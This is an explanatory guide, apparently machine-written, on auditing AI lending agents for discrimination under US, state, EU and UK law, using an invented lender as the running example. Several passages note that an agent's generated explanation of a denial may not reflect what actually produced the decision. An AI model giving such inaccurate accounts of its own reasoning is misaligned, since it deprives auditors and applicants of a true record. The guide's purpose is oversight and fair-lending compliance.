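# Auditing the discretionary judgments of AI agents in lending and account opening

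## What an AI agent decides, and what bank examiners look for

An AI agent in lending is a language model that works through a loan application in steps, using documents and software tools, and then makes or recommends a decision. Lenders commonly apply fixed rules first, which approve the clearly strong applications and deny the clearly weak ones. The applications in between, called referred files, need judgment, which until recently came from a loan officer or an underwriter, the employee who assesses the risk of a loan.

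US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics, and federal agencies send examiners into banks to check that they comply. To audit the judgments of human officers, examiners have long compared the files of similar applicants, tested the decisions statistically and checked the reasons the bank gives. An auditor can use the same methods on an AI agent, with some changes. Patrick Harker, a former Federal Reserve official, argued more generally in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely.

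### One referred file, step by step

Suppose a warehouse worker applies for a home loan. Her credit score is 668, and with the new loan her monthly debt payments would come to $2,150. The lender's rules approve an application automatically if the score is at least 700 and debt payments take up no more than 43% of gross monthly income. They deny it automatically if the score is below 600. Her score falls between the two, so her file goes to the agent. Under the written policy, income counts if it is "stable and likely to continue", and the agent may recommend an exception allowing debt payments of up to 48% of income for an applicant with "compensating factors". Italics mark the discretionary judgments, meaning the choices the policy leaves open.

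1. The agent reads her pay slips and a year of bank statements. It finds a salary of $4,200 a month, overtime averaging $500, and $600 a month from weekend delivery work that she began eight months ago. There are also two large deposits from a relative. *Are they gifts, or loans that she will have to repay?* The agent treats them as gifts.
2. It works out her income. On salary alone, debt payments take up 51.2%, too much even for an exception. With overtime the figure is 45.7%, and with the delivery work as well it is 40.6%, inside the ordinary limit. *Which of this income is "stable"?* The answer can move the same applicant from certain denial to meeting the standard.
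3. Her employment history has a four-month gap. *The agent can overlook the gap, hold it against her or ask for a letter of explanation. If it asks, it also chooses how much help to give,* for instance whether to mention that a note from her former employer would settle the matter.
4. She writes that she left her job to care for her father after an operation and found a new one when he recovered. *The agent judges whether this is good enough* or whether she must send hospital papers too.
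5. Say the agent accepts the letter and counts the overtime but not the delivery work. At 45.7% she needs an exception. She has paid her rent on time for three years and has savings worth two months of loan payments. *Whether that is enough to compensate decides between an exception and a denial.*
6. The agent drafts the reasons. A US lender that denies credit must send an adverse action notice, which gives the reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. Several true statements might fit a denial here: too much debt for her income, too short a time in her job, income that the lender could not verify. *The agent picks which ones to give.*

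A credit score involves none of these choices. A scoring formula assigns a fixed number of points to each of a fixed set of facts and adds them up. If a short time in the current job lowers the score by 25 points, it does so for every applicant, and a letter about a sick father doesn't change the total. Anyone who has the formula can recompute the score and see how much a job gap matters. An agent has no such formula to look up, so examiners can learn how it treats job gaps only from its decisions, which may depend on how an applicant words a letter.

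Maik Taro Wehmeyer's company, Taktile, sells decision software to banks and insurers. In an interview with Mills (2026), *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, he says he would use a fixed rule, such as a ban on approving businesses in a particular country, wherever the answer has to be deterministic. He would use agents for information that needs interpretation, such as financial data scattered across documents.

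### How far lenders use agents for this work

Surveys from 2026 show that banks are using agents, but their estimates of how many vary, and few report on lending separately. In April and May, KPMG found that 39% of large US banks had deployed some kind of agent. In an American Banker survey commissioned by the voice-AI company SoundHound AI, 18% of banking leaders said their bank was actively deploying agents and another 33% said it was running pilots, according to EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI*. Marous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, found that nearly every institution was doing something with agents but only a small fraction were using them in production.

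For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals where agents pose the greatest risk without enough human control. The most common answer, at 33%, was lending and underwriting. Only 12.61% answered "no deployment yet", but that figure is a poor measure of adoption, because a banker whose employer had no agents could easily have picked one of the three other answers.

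The evidence on lending is mostly trade reporting and companies' accounts of their own products. Three levels of use are worth separating, because an agent that types up a memo affects an applicant much less than one that issues a denial.

Drafting and document work are well-established uses of AI in lending. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score companies and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules. First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents for compliance reviews of applicants for government-backed small-business loans. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that these reviews now take less than an hour, down from eight to ten hours. In a pilot at Customers Bank, AI helped close selected commercial loans in seven days instead of the typical 30 to 60. The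 seven-day figure measures speed and doesn't show who made the credit decisions.

Other systems make recommendations. In March 2026 the online mortgage lender Better connected its underwriting system, Tinman, to ChatGPT, so loan officers can ask whether a borrower qualifies and what conditions remain, HousingWire reported. In a 2026 survey of more than 250 mortgage brokers, who arrange loans without making them, 26% had deployed AI-backed underwriting or income verification, according to Mortgage Professional America's *The Intelligence Advantage*. An agent from the software company Tavant goes further, producing a pre-approval letter for a named buyer and amount from a single prompt by a real estate professional, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026).

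Better comes closest to letting a system decide. Its chief executive, Vishal Garg, cited a median underwriting time of 2 minutes and 24 seconds in Inman's *Better Claims Its New AI App Can Underwrite Loans In Seconds* (2026), and the company says Tinman completes the whole review in many cases. But licensed underwriters step in when a file has irregularities or needs professional judgment, and the fastest files are standard loans to well-qualified salaried borrowers, the opposite of referred files. Wehmeyer describes a similar division at banks and insurers, where agents start with simple cases and people keep the complex ones. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) mentions many banks deploying autonomous agents in underwriting but names none. None of these accounts describes an agent that denies referred files on its own.

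*Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) describes an October survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries. Of those surveyed, 76% expected AI to make risk decisions by itself within five years, and about a quarter expected it within two. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI to banks, paid for the survey. Even when AI only makes recommendations, staff may defer to it instead of checking it. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, warned of this habit, called automation bias, in American Banker. If staff accept nearly every recommendation, an auditor has good reason to treat the recommendations as decisions.

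### The kinds of discrimination

A prohibited basis is a characteristic on which the law forbids a lender to discriminate. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act define these bases. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all credit, including business loans, and prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or the good-faith exercise of rights under consumer credit law. The Fair Housing Act covers home lending and prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability, or familial status, which mainly means having children at home. A mortgage lender must follow both laws, so it may not, for example, turn down an applicant because part of her income is public assistance.

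A proxy is a fact that stands in for a prohibited basis. The classic example is the neighborhood. A lender that refuses loans in certain districts because of the race of the people who live there is redlining, even if nobody records an applicant's race. An agent that reads whole files encounters many more possible proxies. Regular transfers to relatives abroad can stand in for national origin, and a career break to care for family can stand in for sex.

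Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a prohibited basis. Examiners work from the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a 2009 document that carries the names of five federal agencies. It gives the example of a credit card with a limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for those over 30. This is "overt" disparate treatment because the policy itself mentions age.

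More often the evidence comes from comparing applicants. In another FDIC example, a white couple apply for a car loan, and the lender finds a court judgment on their credit report. The lender discusses it with them, learns that the court has since vacated the judgment, and grants the loan. When a minority couple apply for a similar loan and their report also contains adverse information, the lender denies them without a conversation. Each file may look fine on its own, because the discrimination lies in the difference in help. An agent can produce the same difference by asking one applicant for a letter explaining a job gap and denying another with the same gap.

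A lender that appears to have treated similar applicants differently on a prohibited basis has to explain why, and if the explanation is not credible, the examining agency may find that the lender discriminated. Examiners do not have to show prejudice or a conscious intention to discriminate. OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), the handbook for examiners at the agency that supervises national banks, adds that a difference in treatment without a legitimate reason may itself be a sign of intent.

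Disparate impact concerns neutral practices. In an example from the FDIC procedures, a lender's rule against home loans under $60,000 applies to everyone but disproportionately excludes minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of the houses where they live. Such a disparity does not prove a violation. The lender can justify the rule with actual evidence of business necessity, but may still be in violation if another rule would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. Disparate impact now has a smaller role in US supervision, and the OCC removed it from the handbook in July 2025.

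The warehouse worker's file could raise either problem. If the agent requires hospital paperwork from Black applicants but accepts white applicants' explanations without it, that is disparate treatment. If it never counts income from delivery work for anyone, and Black applicants at this lender rely on that income more, the result may be a disparate impact.

### Why discretion is a warning sign

The FDIC procedures focus on applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because the outcome in clear cases is the same whoever reads the file. Close cases give the lender more room for discretion and more need to use it. Whether these applicants qualify can also depend on how much the lender helps them, by proposing a fix for a credit problem or pointing out a compensating factor. Lenders do not have to offer this help, but if they do, they must offer it without discrimination.

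Several items on the examiners' list of risk factors are about discretion:

- vague or unduly subjective criteria for approving loans
- no clear guidance on when to make exceptions
- loan files that do not document the reasons for an exception
- a relatively high share of exceptions, or of decisions that override the credit score
- broad freedom to set prices

Examiners may turn their attention elsewhere if earlier examinations have gone well and other conditions are met, including that staff have no discretion over price or credit terms.

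An agent that handles referred files would trigger many of the items on this list by design, because "compensating factors" is a vague criterion and making exceptions is part of the agent's job. It should probably do better than a busy loan officer on documentation, since it can write out a full explanation every time, though that explanation may not give the real grounds for the decision.

Examiners also look for two risk factors that can appear without a denial: differences between groups in processing times, and a higher share of withdrawn or incomplete applications from one group. Each extra document an agent requests lengthens the process and gives the applicant another chance to give up, and an audit of denials alone would miss the applicants who do.

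### Where an agent differs from a loan officer

For legal purposes, an AI agent's decisions are closely comparable to a loan officer's. Both start from the same file and the same loosely worded policy, and their decisions leave the same kind of record. The test for disparate treatment concerns how the lender treated people, so it works the same way whether a person or an AI agent made the decision.

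The biggest practical difference between auditing an agent and auditing a loan officer is that an auditor can re-run the agent. A loan officer can't be expected to give last month's file a fresh reading just because it has a new name on it. With an agent, the auditor can easily do a paired re-run, submitting the same file twice with a single group-related detail changed. But an agent may approve a file on one run and deny the identical file on the next, and because of this re-run noise, one changed answer proves little.

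Scale also matters, because an agent's small bias can cause more wrongful denials than one loan officer's larger bias. Suppose 40 loan officers each decide 25 applications a year from Black applicants. If one officer denies these applicants 10 percentage points more often than the files justify, two or three people are wrongly denied each year. If an agent handles all 1,000 files and denies these applicants only 2 points more often than justified, 20 are. Examiners can compare underwriting centers to find the one with the worst record, but they can't make that comparison when one version of an agent does all the work. Several lenders may also share a system. Better's platform serves a number of partners, including a top-five non-bank mortgage originator, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Better Loan Volume Surges 89% As Tinman AI Partnerships Fuel Growth*. Sultan Meghji, a former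 chief innovation officer of the FDIC, told American Banker that the worst case is a quiet one, in which a drifting model makes thousands of slightly wrong or discriminatory decisions a day for months because nobody is measuring.

An agent's judgments can also change overnight if a vendor replaces the underlying model or an employee rewrites a paragraph of the instructions. The agent might then weigh job gaps differently, for example. People's habits change too, but rarely all at once. Under the FDIC procedures, after one bank buys another, examiners should not compare applications judged under the old bank's standards with those judged under the buyer's. They should apply the same caution to decisions from two versions of an agent.

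Finally, an agent has no motive for an auditor to examine. Examiners interview loan officers, and a remark that reveals a stereotype can become evidence. They also look at pay, because an officer who earns a commission on each approved loan has a reason to spend time on the easy applications, but an agent earns no commission. An auditor can ask an agent why it denied an application, but the answer is newly generated text that may not describe what produced the decision. Disparate treatment does not require proof of a motive, which limits the legal effect, but the auditor has to rely more on what the agent did across many files.

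### The example lender

The lender in the warehouse worker's case is invented, and it serves as the running example. It makes home loans in the United States, where most mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, so it can sort its decisions by group. Its agent's recommendations take effect without a person's review, which puts this lender ahead of the practice that Better describes. White applicants are the control group, meaning the applicants with whom an auditor compares a protected group. In one year the agent decides 4,000 referred files:

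| Applicants | Referred files | Approved | Denied | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 | 30% |
| Black | 1,000 | 640 | 360 | 36% |

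## The discrimination and supervision rules in force in December 2026

The example lender's agent denied 360 of 1,000 Black applicants (36%) and 30% of white applicants. At the white rate, it would have denied 300 Black applicants. The applicable law determines what an auditor should look for when investigating the 60 extra denials.

To test for disparate treatment, the auditor compares how the agent handled similar applicants. To test for disparate impact, the auditor examines a practice the agent applies to everyone, such as refusing to count income from delivery work.

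In the United States, the ban on disparate treatment covers all credit. The main federal credit regulation stopped covering disparate impact in July 2026, but disparate impact rules still apply to home loans and under some state laws. A mortgage lender that knows only about the July change could mistakenly stop auditing for disparate impact.

### The new Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a short statute, and lenders mostly work from Regulation B, the detailed rules that implement it. The Federal Reserve Board wrote them, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011. From 1977, Regulation B referred to disparate impact as an "effects test".

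The Bureau removed the effects test in a final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which was published on April 22 and took effect on July 21. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the test. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) calls the rule the most significant change since the regulation began.

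The rule also restricted special purpose credit programs, which let lenders set up credit for disadvantaged groups, and narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only statements, including images, and no longer covers "acts or practices". A statement violates the ban only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that it would lead a reasonable person to expect a denial or worse terms on a prohibited basis. The ban still applies to what an agent tells people before they apply, because each of its messages is a written statement.

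Much of Regulation B stayed the same. Lenders still have to keep records and send adverse action notices, and the prohibited bases for ordinary lending have not changed.

### The dispute over the statute

The Bureau bases its case on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed characteristics. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to the mindset of the people acting, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. Employment law has such a phrase, covering acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Bureau found no similar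 phrase in the credit law. It also cited a 2005 case in which the justices agreed that one section of the age discrimination law, which lacks such a phrase, does not cover disparate impact.

The National Consumer Law Center, which trains lawyers who represent borrowers, replied in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, three years before Congress passed the credit law. A Senate committee wrote in its report on the 1976 amendments that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau accepts that the report supports an effects test, but answers that a committee report cannot supply what the statute lacks, and that the Federal Reserve Board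 relied only on such reports when it wrote the test.

*Inclusive Communities* also held that the Fair Housing Act's section on lending covers disparate impact, even though that section forbids discrimination "because of race" and, like the credit law, has no wording about effects. This is awkward for the Bureau, which responds that the section sits beside an exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race. The Bureau argues that this exemption would be pointless if the law reached only disparate treatment, so Congress must have had disparate impact in mind. The credit law also has exemptions, such as one for scoring systems that consider age, but they excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. This distinction is real, but the holding still shows that a section can cover disparate impact without the effects wording the Bureau was looking for.

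Opponents of the rule also cited the section on punitive damages, under which courts must weigh how far a lender's violation "was intentional". They argued that this phrase would add little if every violation had to be intentional. The Bureau replied that the phrase could distinguish degrees of intent, from recklessness to deliberate purpose.

Earlier court decisions do not settle whether the credit law allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed, without deciding, that the law allows them. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

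The Bureau worries that lenders who fear disparate impact claims will start to consider race when they set policy, and that the extra burden on AI developers could hold back models that would expand access to credit. Many opponents answered that disparate impact matters most for automated lending, because intent is so hard to prove there. That objection is especially strong for AI agents, which have no motive for an investigator to uncover. The Bureau replied that any gap in the statute was Congress's choice.

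Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate impact claim under the Act, but would have to persuade the court that the Bureau's reading of the Act is wrong.

### Proxies and statistics under the new rule

The Bureau kept a limited rule on proxies. Under its new official commentary, a neutral criterion still violates the Act if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and is "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that ground. An auditor therefore has to establish both that the criterion stands in for the protected characteristic and that someone designed or applied it with that intention.

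An agent might mark down applicants who send money to relatives abroad. If an employee wrote that instruction to keep immigrants out, the new wording clearly covers it. If the agent picked up the association from its training data, the wording may not cover it, because no person designed or applied the criterion with that aim. The case is harder if the lender discovers the pattern in an audit and leaves it in place. A plaintiff could argue that the lender then "applied" the criterion, but a court would have to decide whether knowing about the pattern amounts to intending it.

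An agent might also react to race itself. Suppose it approves the warehouse worker's file under one name but consistently denies the same file under a name more common among Black Americans. A name has no bearing on whether she can repay, so the obvious explanation is that the agent is responding to the race the name suggests. That looks like ordinary disparate treatment. A lender might still argue that nobody intended it, and it is unclear how courts will apply intention to an agent. The auditor should preserve the instructions, the test results and the record of who saw them, because they are the best evidence of what people at the lender knew and chose.

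Statistics can still support a disparate treatment case under the rule. Some coverage could give the impression that they no longer matter. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), for example, describes disparate impact as "statistical analyses for identifying discriminatory lending practices", but disparate impact is a ground of liability, while statistics are a form of evidence. During the rulemaking, one industry commenter asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment. Another asked it to state that a lender's falling behind its peers in applications or loans is not enough by itself. The CFPB declined both requests because it thought courts were better placed to decide what evidence is enough.

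It also declined to confirm that lenders may estimate applicants' race from other data to check their own compliance, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The refusal does not prohibit the practice, and it matters less to the example lender, which must record race under mortgage rules, than to a car lender or card issuer that has to estimate it.

So the six-point gap is still useful evidence under the new Regulation B, but the auditor now needs to show that differences between the files do not explain the gap and that race may. Showing that a uniform practice produces it is no longer enough under the regulation.

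### The court challenges

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule, but neither stopped it from taking effect. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization, filed the first in Washington on May 27 with the advocacy group Rise Economy and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI. The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts (NFHA, 2026). They also object to the rulemaking process, including a comment period of about a month and what they consider an inadequate analysis of costs and benefits.

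The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, which could have kept the old rule in place during the case. Under the court's schedule, both sides can file briefs until January 12, 2027, and the plaintiffs' next brief is due on December 22 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau.

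The second case began in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They challenge all three parts of the rule.

Lenders have a practical reason to keep the data that a disparate impact analysis would need, because a court could restore the effects test, possibly in 2027. A lender that has kept its files and recorded which version of the agent decided each one could then run the analysis on past decisions, which would be impossible without the files.

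### Home loans under the Fair Housing Act

The example lender makes home loans, so the Fair Housing Act also applies to it. That Act still allows disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court recognized them in 2015, and a change to Regulation B cannot undo the Court's reading of a different statute. The Act covers loans to buy, repair or improve a home, as well as home equity loans and second mortgages.

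On January 14, 2026, the federal housing department, HUD, proposed repealing the regulations that since 2013 have set out who must prove what in a disparate impact case (HUD, 2026). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains that the proposal would leave the standards entirely to the courts. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule. Repeal would make cases less predictable, since courts might divide the burden of proof differently, but borrowers could still sue.

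The two Acts protect different characteristics, and that difference has mattered much more since July. Suppose the example lender's agent discounts part-time earnings for everyone, which disproportionately hurts both disabled applicants and applicants over 65. The disabled applicants may have a federal disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. The older applicants have no such claim over the same practice on the same loan, because only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age and the revised Regulation B does not allow disparate impact claims.

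### What federal agencies no longer enforce

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as possible, and they have been removing it from their work since. The OCC dropped it from its examinations in July 2025, and the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration made similar changes later that year. The Federal Trade Commission, which oversees many nonbank lenders, has also ended disparate impact enforcement, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

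A bank should therefore not expect its federal examiner to raise a disparate impact problem, even for home loans. This change in supervision leaves liability for mortgages intact, so borrowers, civil rights groups and state officials can still bring cases. A mortgage lender can now infer very little about its exposure to disparate impact claims from a clean federal examination.

Disparate treatment remains part of federal supervision.

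### State law

Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, according to NCLC, and state courts need not follow the Bureau when interpreting them. Whether these laws cover disparate impact varies, and the question is settled by regulation in some states and by court decision in others. NCLC singles out California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in a letter that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

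State officials have publicly said they intend to enforce these laws. On September 17, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

**New Jersey** has defined the disparate-impact test in the most detail. On December 15, 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted a rule that covers home lending, and state officials have said the rule's provisions on automated decision tools apply to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block the rule. By the association's account, reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), a challenger can rely on national, state or census figures instead of data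 on the lender's own applicants, and does not have to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. The association also says that a home lender must prove that no less discriminatory way of reaching its goal existed. This account comes from an opponent of the rule, and no court had ruled when the suit began, but lenders in the state would be wise to prepare for these requirements.

If the description of the New Jersey rule is right, an audit there would have to produce a record of the alternative ways of treating delivery income that the example lender tried. Under a test that puts the burden on the challenger, the lender could wait for someone else to propose a better one.

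The association also argues that lenders would be safest from claims under the rule if they took race into account, which federal law prohibits. The Bureau raised the same concern about the effects test. Opponents of the Bureau's rule responded that the Bureau had given no example of a lender doing this. The safe course for an auditor is to include race in the test data but never let the agent use it to decide a case. Choosing one version of an agent over another because it produces a smaller gap is more contested, even when neither version has access to race.

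**Massachusetts** has already applied its law to automated underwriting. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over allegations including that the company's underwriting model unfairly harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. State law now matters most for credit such as student loans, which fall outside the Fair Housing Act.

**California** bans practices with a discriminatory effect in housing, including home finance. Its privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions, including lending decisions. The rules require notices and, in some cases, a way to opt out, with compliance due from January 1, 2027. However, the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs, which leaves much of an ordinary loan file outside the rules.

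In 2024, Colorado passed a law targeting "algorithmic discrimination" in lending and other important decisions. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, as arguments over its content continued. An auditor there should confirm which version of the law applied on the date of each decision.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A proposal in Congress to block them for ten years failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order that criticized Colorado's law and told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a change would have to come from Congress or a judge. Even a successful challenge to an AI law might not affect older credit discrimination statutes, because they apply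 to any lender, whether it uses an agent or human underwriters.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law bans disparate impact, which it calls "indirect discrimination", on grounds of race or sex in the supply of services, including credit. Protection on other grounds depends more on each member state's law. A lender can defend a practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

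The EU AI Act also regulates the AI system itself. It classifies AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when the AI is used to detect fraud. An agent judging the warehouse worker's application would be high-risk, but one judging a loan to a company generally would not. The developer must manage risks, examine training data for bias, and build in logging and human oversight. Before using the system, the lender must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The lender must also keep the system's logs and assign people to oversee it.

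These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The ban on indirect discrimination applies regardless of that timetable.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination by lenders. Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the lender cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. This helps applicants assessed by an AI agent, who may be able to show a pattern long before anyone can explain it. Age is a partial exception, because financial firms may use it to assess risk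 if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source.

### Supervision of the systems themselves

Discrimination law governs how a lender treats people. Bank supervisors also review whether a bank's models work properly, using guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. The three main federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, and the OCC's is Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

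The guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring and the use of vendors' products, but it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rules, because it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates.

If the example lender were a bank, the guidance would cover its credit score but not its agent or its rule denying applicants who score below 600. Excluding the rule hardly matters, since anyone can read and check it, but the agent makes the least predictable decisions of the three.

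The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models. The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

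The OCC then issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on November 4. "Super intelligence" is the agency's term for the AI that banks use in normal business, not for machines more intelligent than people. The bulletin gives examiners a framework with six headings for reviewing these systems. It imposes no binding requirements on banks, and the OCC says their existing legal duties are unchanged.

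Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, objected that the framework neglects fair lending. The OCC can answer that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act apply to an agent's decisions whether or not a bulletin on AI discusses them. Those laws determine what the bank owes its applicants, but Better Markets' criticism is about what examiners will check. An examiner could find an agent secure, well documented and reliable without ever comparing its denials by race. A bank that wants to know about the 60 extra denials has to commission that comparison itself.

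### Which test applies where

| Jurisdiction and law | Test | Evidence an audit needs |
|---|---|---|
| US, all credit: Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Disparate treatment, including intentional use of proxies. Two lawsuits seek to restore disparate impact. | Comparisons of similar files, paired re-runs, statistics that account for differences between files, and records of what staff knew and chose |
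| US, home loans: Fair Housing Act | Disparate treatment and disparate impact | Evidence of different treatment, plus each practice's effect by group, its business reason and the alternatives |
| New Jersey, home loans | Disparate treatment and disparate impact, with a challenge pending | Evidence of different treatment, effects by group, and the lender's own proof that no less discriminatory option would do |
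| Other US states | Disparate treatment, with disparate impact in some states | Depends on the state and the type of loan |
| European Union | Direct and indirect discrimination, with separate AI Act duties for credit scoring | Effects by group and proof that the practice is necessary; for the AI Act, logs, bias checks and records of human oversight |
| Great Britain: Equality Act 2010 | Direct and indirect discrimination | Comparisons of similar applicants, effects by group and proof that the practice is proportionate |

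## Setting the scope and keeping the records

Before comparing any files, an auditor has to decide which of the agent's choices to examine and check that the lender has kept enough records to examine them. The six-point gap between Black and white applicants at the example lender is the combined result of many separate choices, and the agent may treat both groups alike in most of them.

### Listing the agent's judgments

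The auditor should start with the lender's written policy, because every vague phrase in it ("stable and likely to continue", "compensating factors") requires the agent to make a judgment. The policy won't reveal all the agent's judgments, so the auditor should also read the list of tools the agent can use. If the agent can send messages, it decides whom to write to and what to tell them. If it can close a file as incomplete, it decides how long to wait for a missing bank statement. Reading a few dozen complete case logs will usually reveal some choices that nobody planned.

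For the example lender, the list might look like this:

- which income to count, and which debts
- whether to accept an explanation for a job gap, a late payment or a large deposit
- whether to request more documents, which ones, and how many reminders to send
- whether to suggest a remedy, such as paying off a credit card
- whether to make an exception to the 43% limit
- whether to hand the file to a human underwriter
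- when to close a file after the applicant stops replying
- which reasons to give for a denial, and how to word replies

An auditor can easily miss the help an agent gives applicants, because it is scattered through the agent's messages. The OCC handbook has examiners ask whether staff routinely tell weak applicants that a guarantor would improve their chances, and whether they advise people short of cash on how to use gift money. An auditor can search the agent's messages for the same advice.

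When the agent hands a file to a person, that applicant drops out of the agent's figures. Suppose the agent passes its hardest files from Black applicants to an underwriter, who denies them. The 4,000 decisions would omit those denials, and the agent's record would look better than the lender's. The auditor should therefore count each handover as a separate outcome.

### Ranking them

Three of the examiners' risk factors are especially useful for ranking the judgments: vague criteria, frequent exceptions and thin documentation. These are invented figures for the example lender:

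| Judgment | Guidance in the policy | Files a year | What the file usually contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which income to count | "Stable and likely to continue" | 2,100 | The total, rarely a reason |
| Explanations of job gaps | None | 600 | "Accepted" or "not accepted" |
| Exceptions to the 43% limit | "Compensating factors" | 900 | A written reason |
| Requests for documents | None | 2,800 | Every message |
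| Choice of denial reasons | A standard list | 1,260 | The notice |

The audit starts with how the agent assesses income, because the criterion is vague, it affects more than half the files, and the agent seldom records why it left income out. Job gaps affect fewer people, but the agent has no guidance on them and records only one word. Exceptions appear in 900 of 4,000 files, but the agent records reasons that the auditor can check. Document requests would become a higher priority if Black applicants turned out to withdraw more often.

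When examiners choose what to review under the FDIC procedures, they consider risk factors but also give priority to areas with good data, a high volume of loans and a weak compliance program. Thin documentation is therefore a reason both for and against reviewing an area, since it raises the risk but makes a reliable finding harder to reach. An auditor can do little about old files in which human officers gave no reasons, but can learn a good deal about an agent from test files while the lender starts keeping better records.

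### Choosing products, groups and periods

Examiners use the term "focal point" for each combination of loan product, market, decision center, period, prohibited basis and control group that they might examine. One focal point for the example lender would be a comparison of Black applicants with white applicants for home-purchase loans across its whole market, decided by the agent over the past twelve months.

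Home-purchase, home-improvement and refinancing loans belong in separate groups. Under the FDIC procedures, examiners normally don't look for racial discrimination in underwriting at a center with fewer than five denials of minority applicants. If only four of the 360 Black applicants the agent denied had wanted home-improvement loans, the auditor would normally exclude that product. The procedures allow exceptions, such as when a lender approves almost all of 100 control group applicants but denies all four applicants from the protected group. Five denials are enough to start comparing files by hand, but statistical tests need many more.

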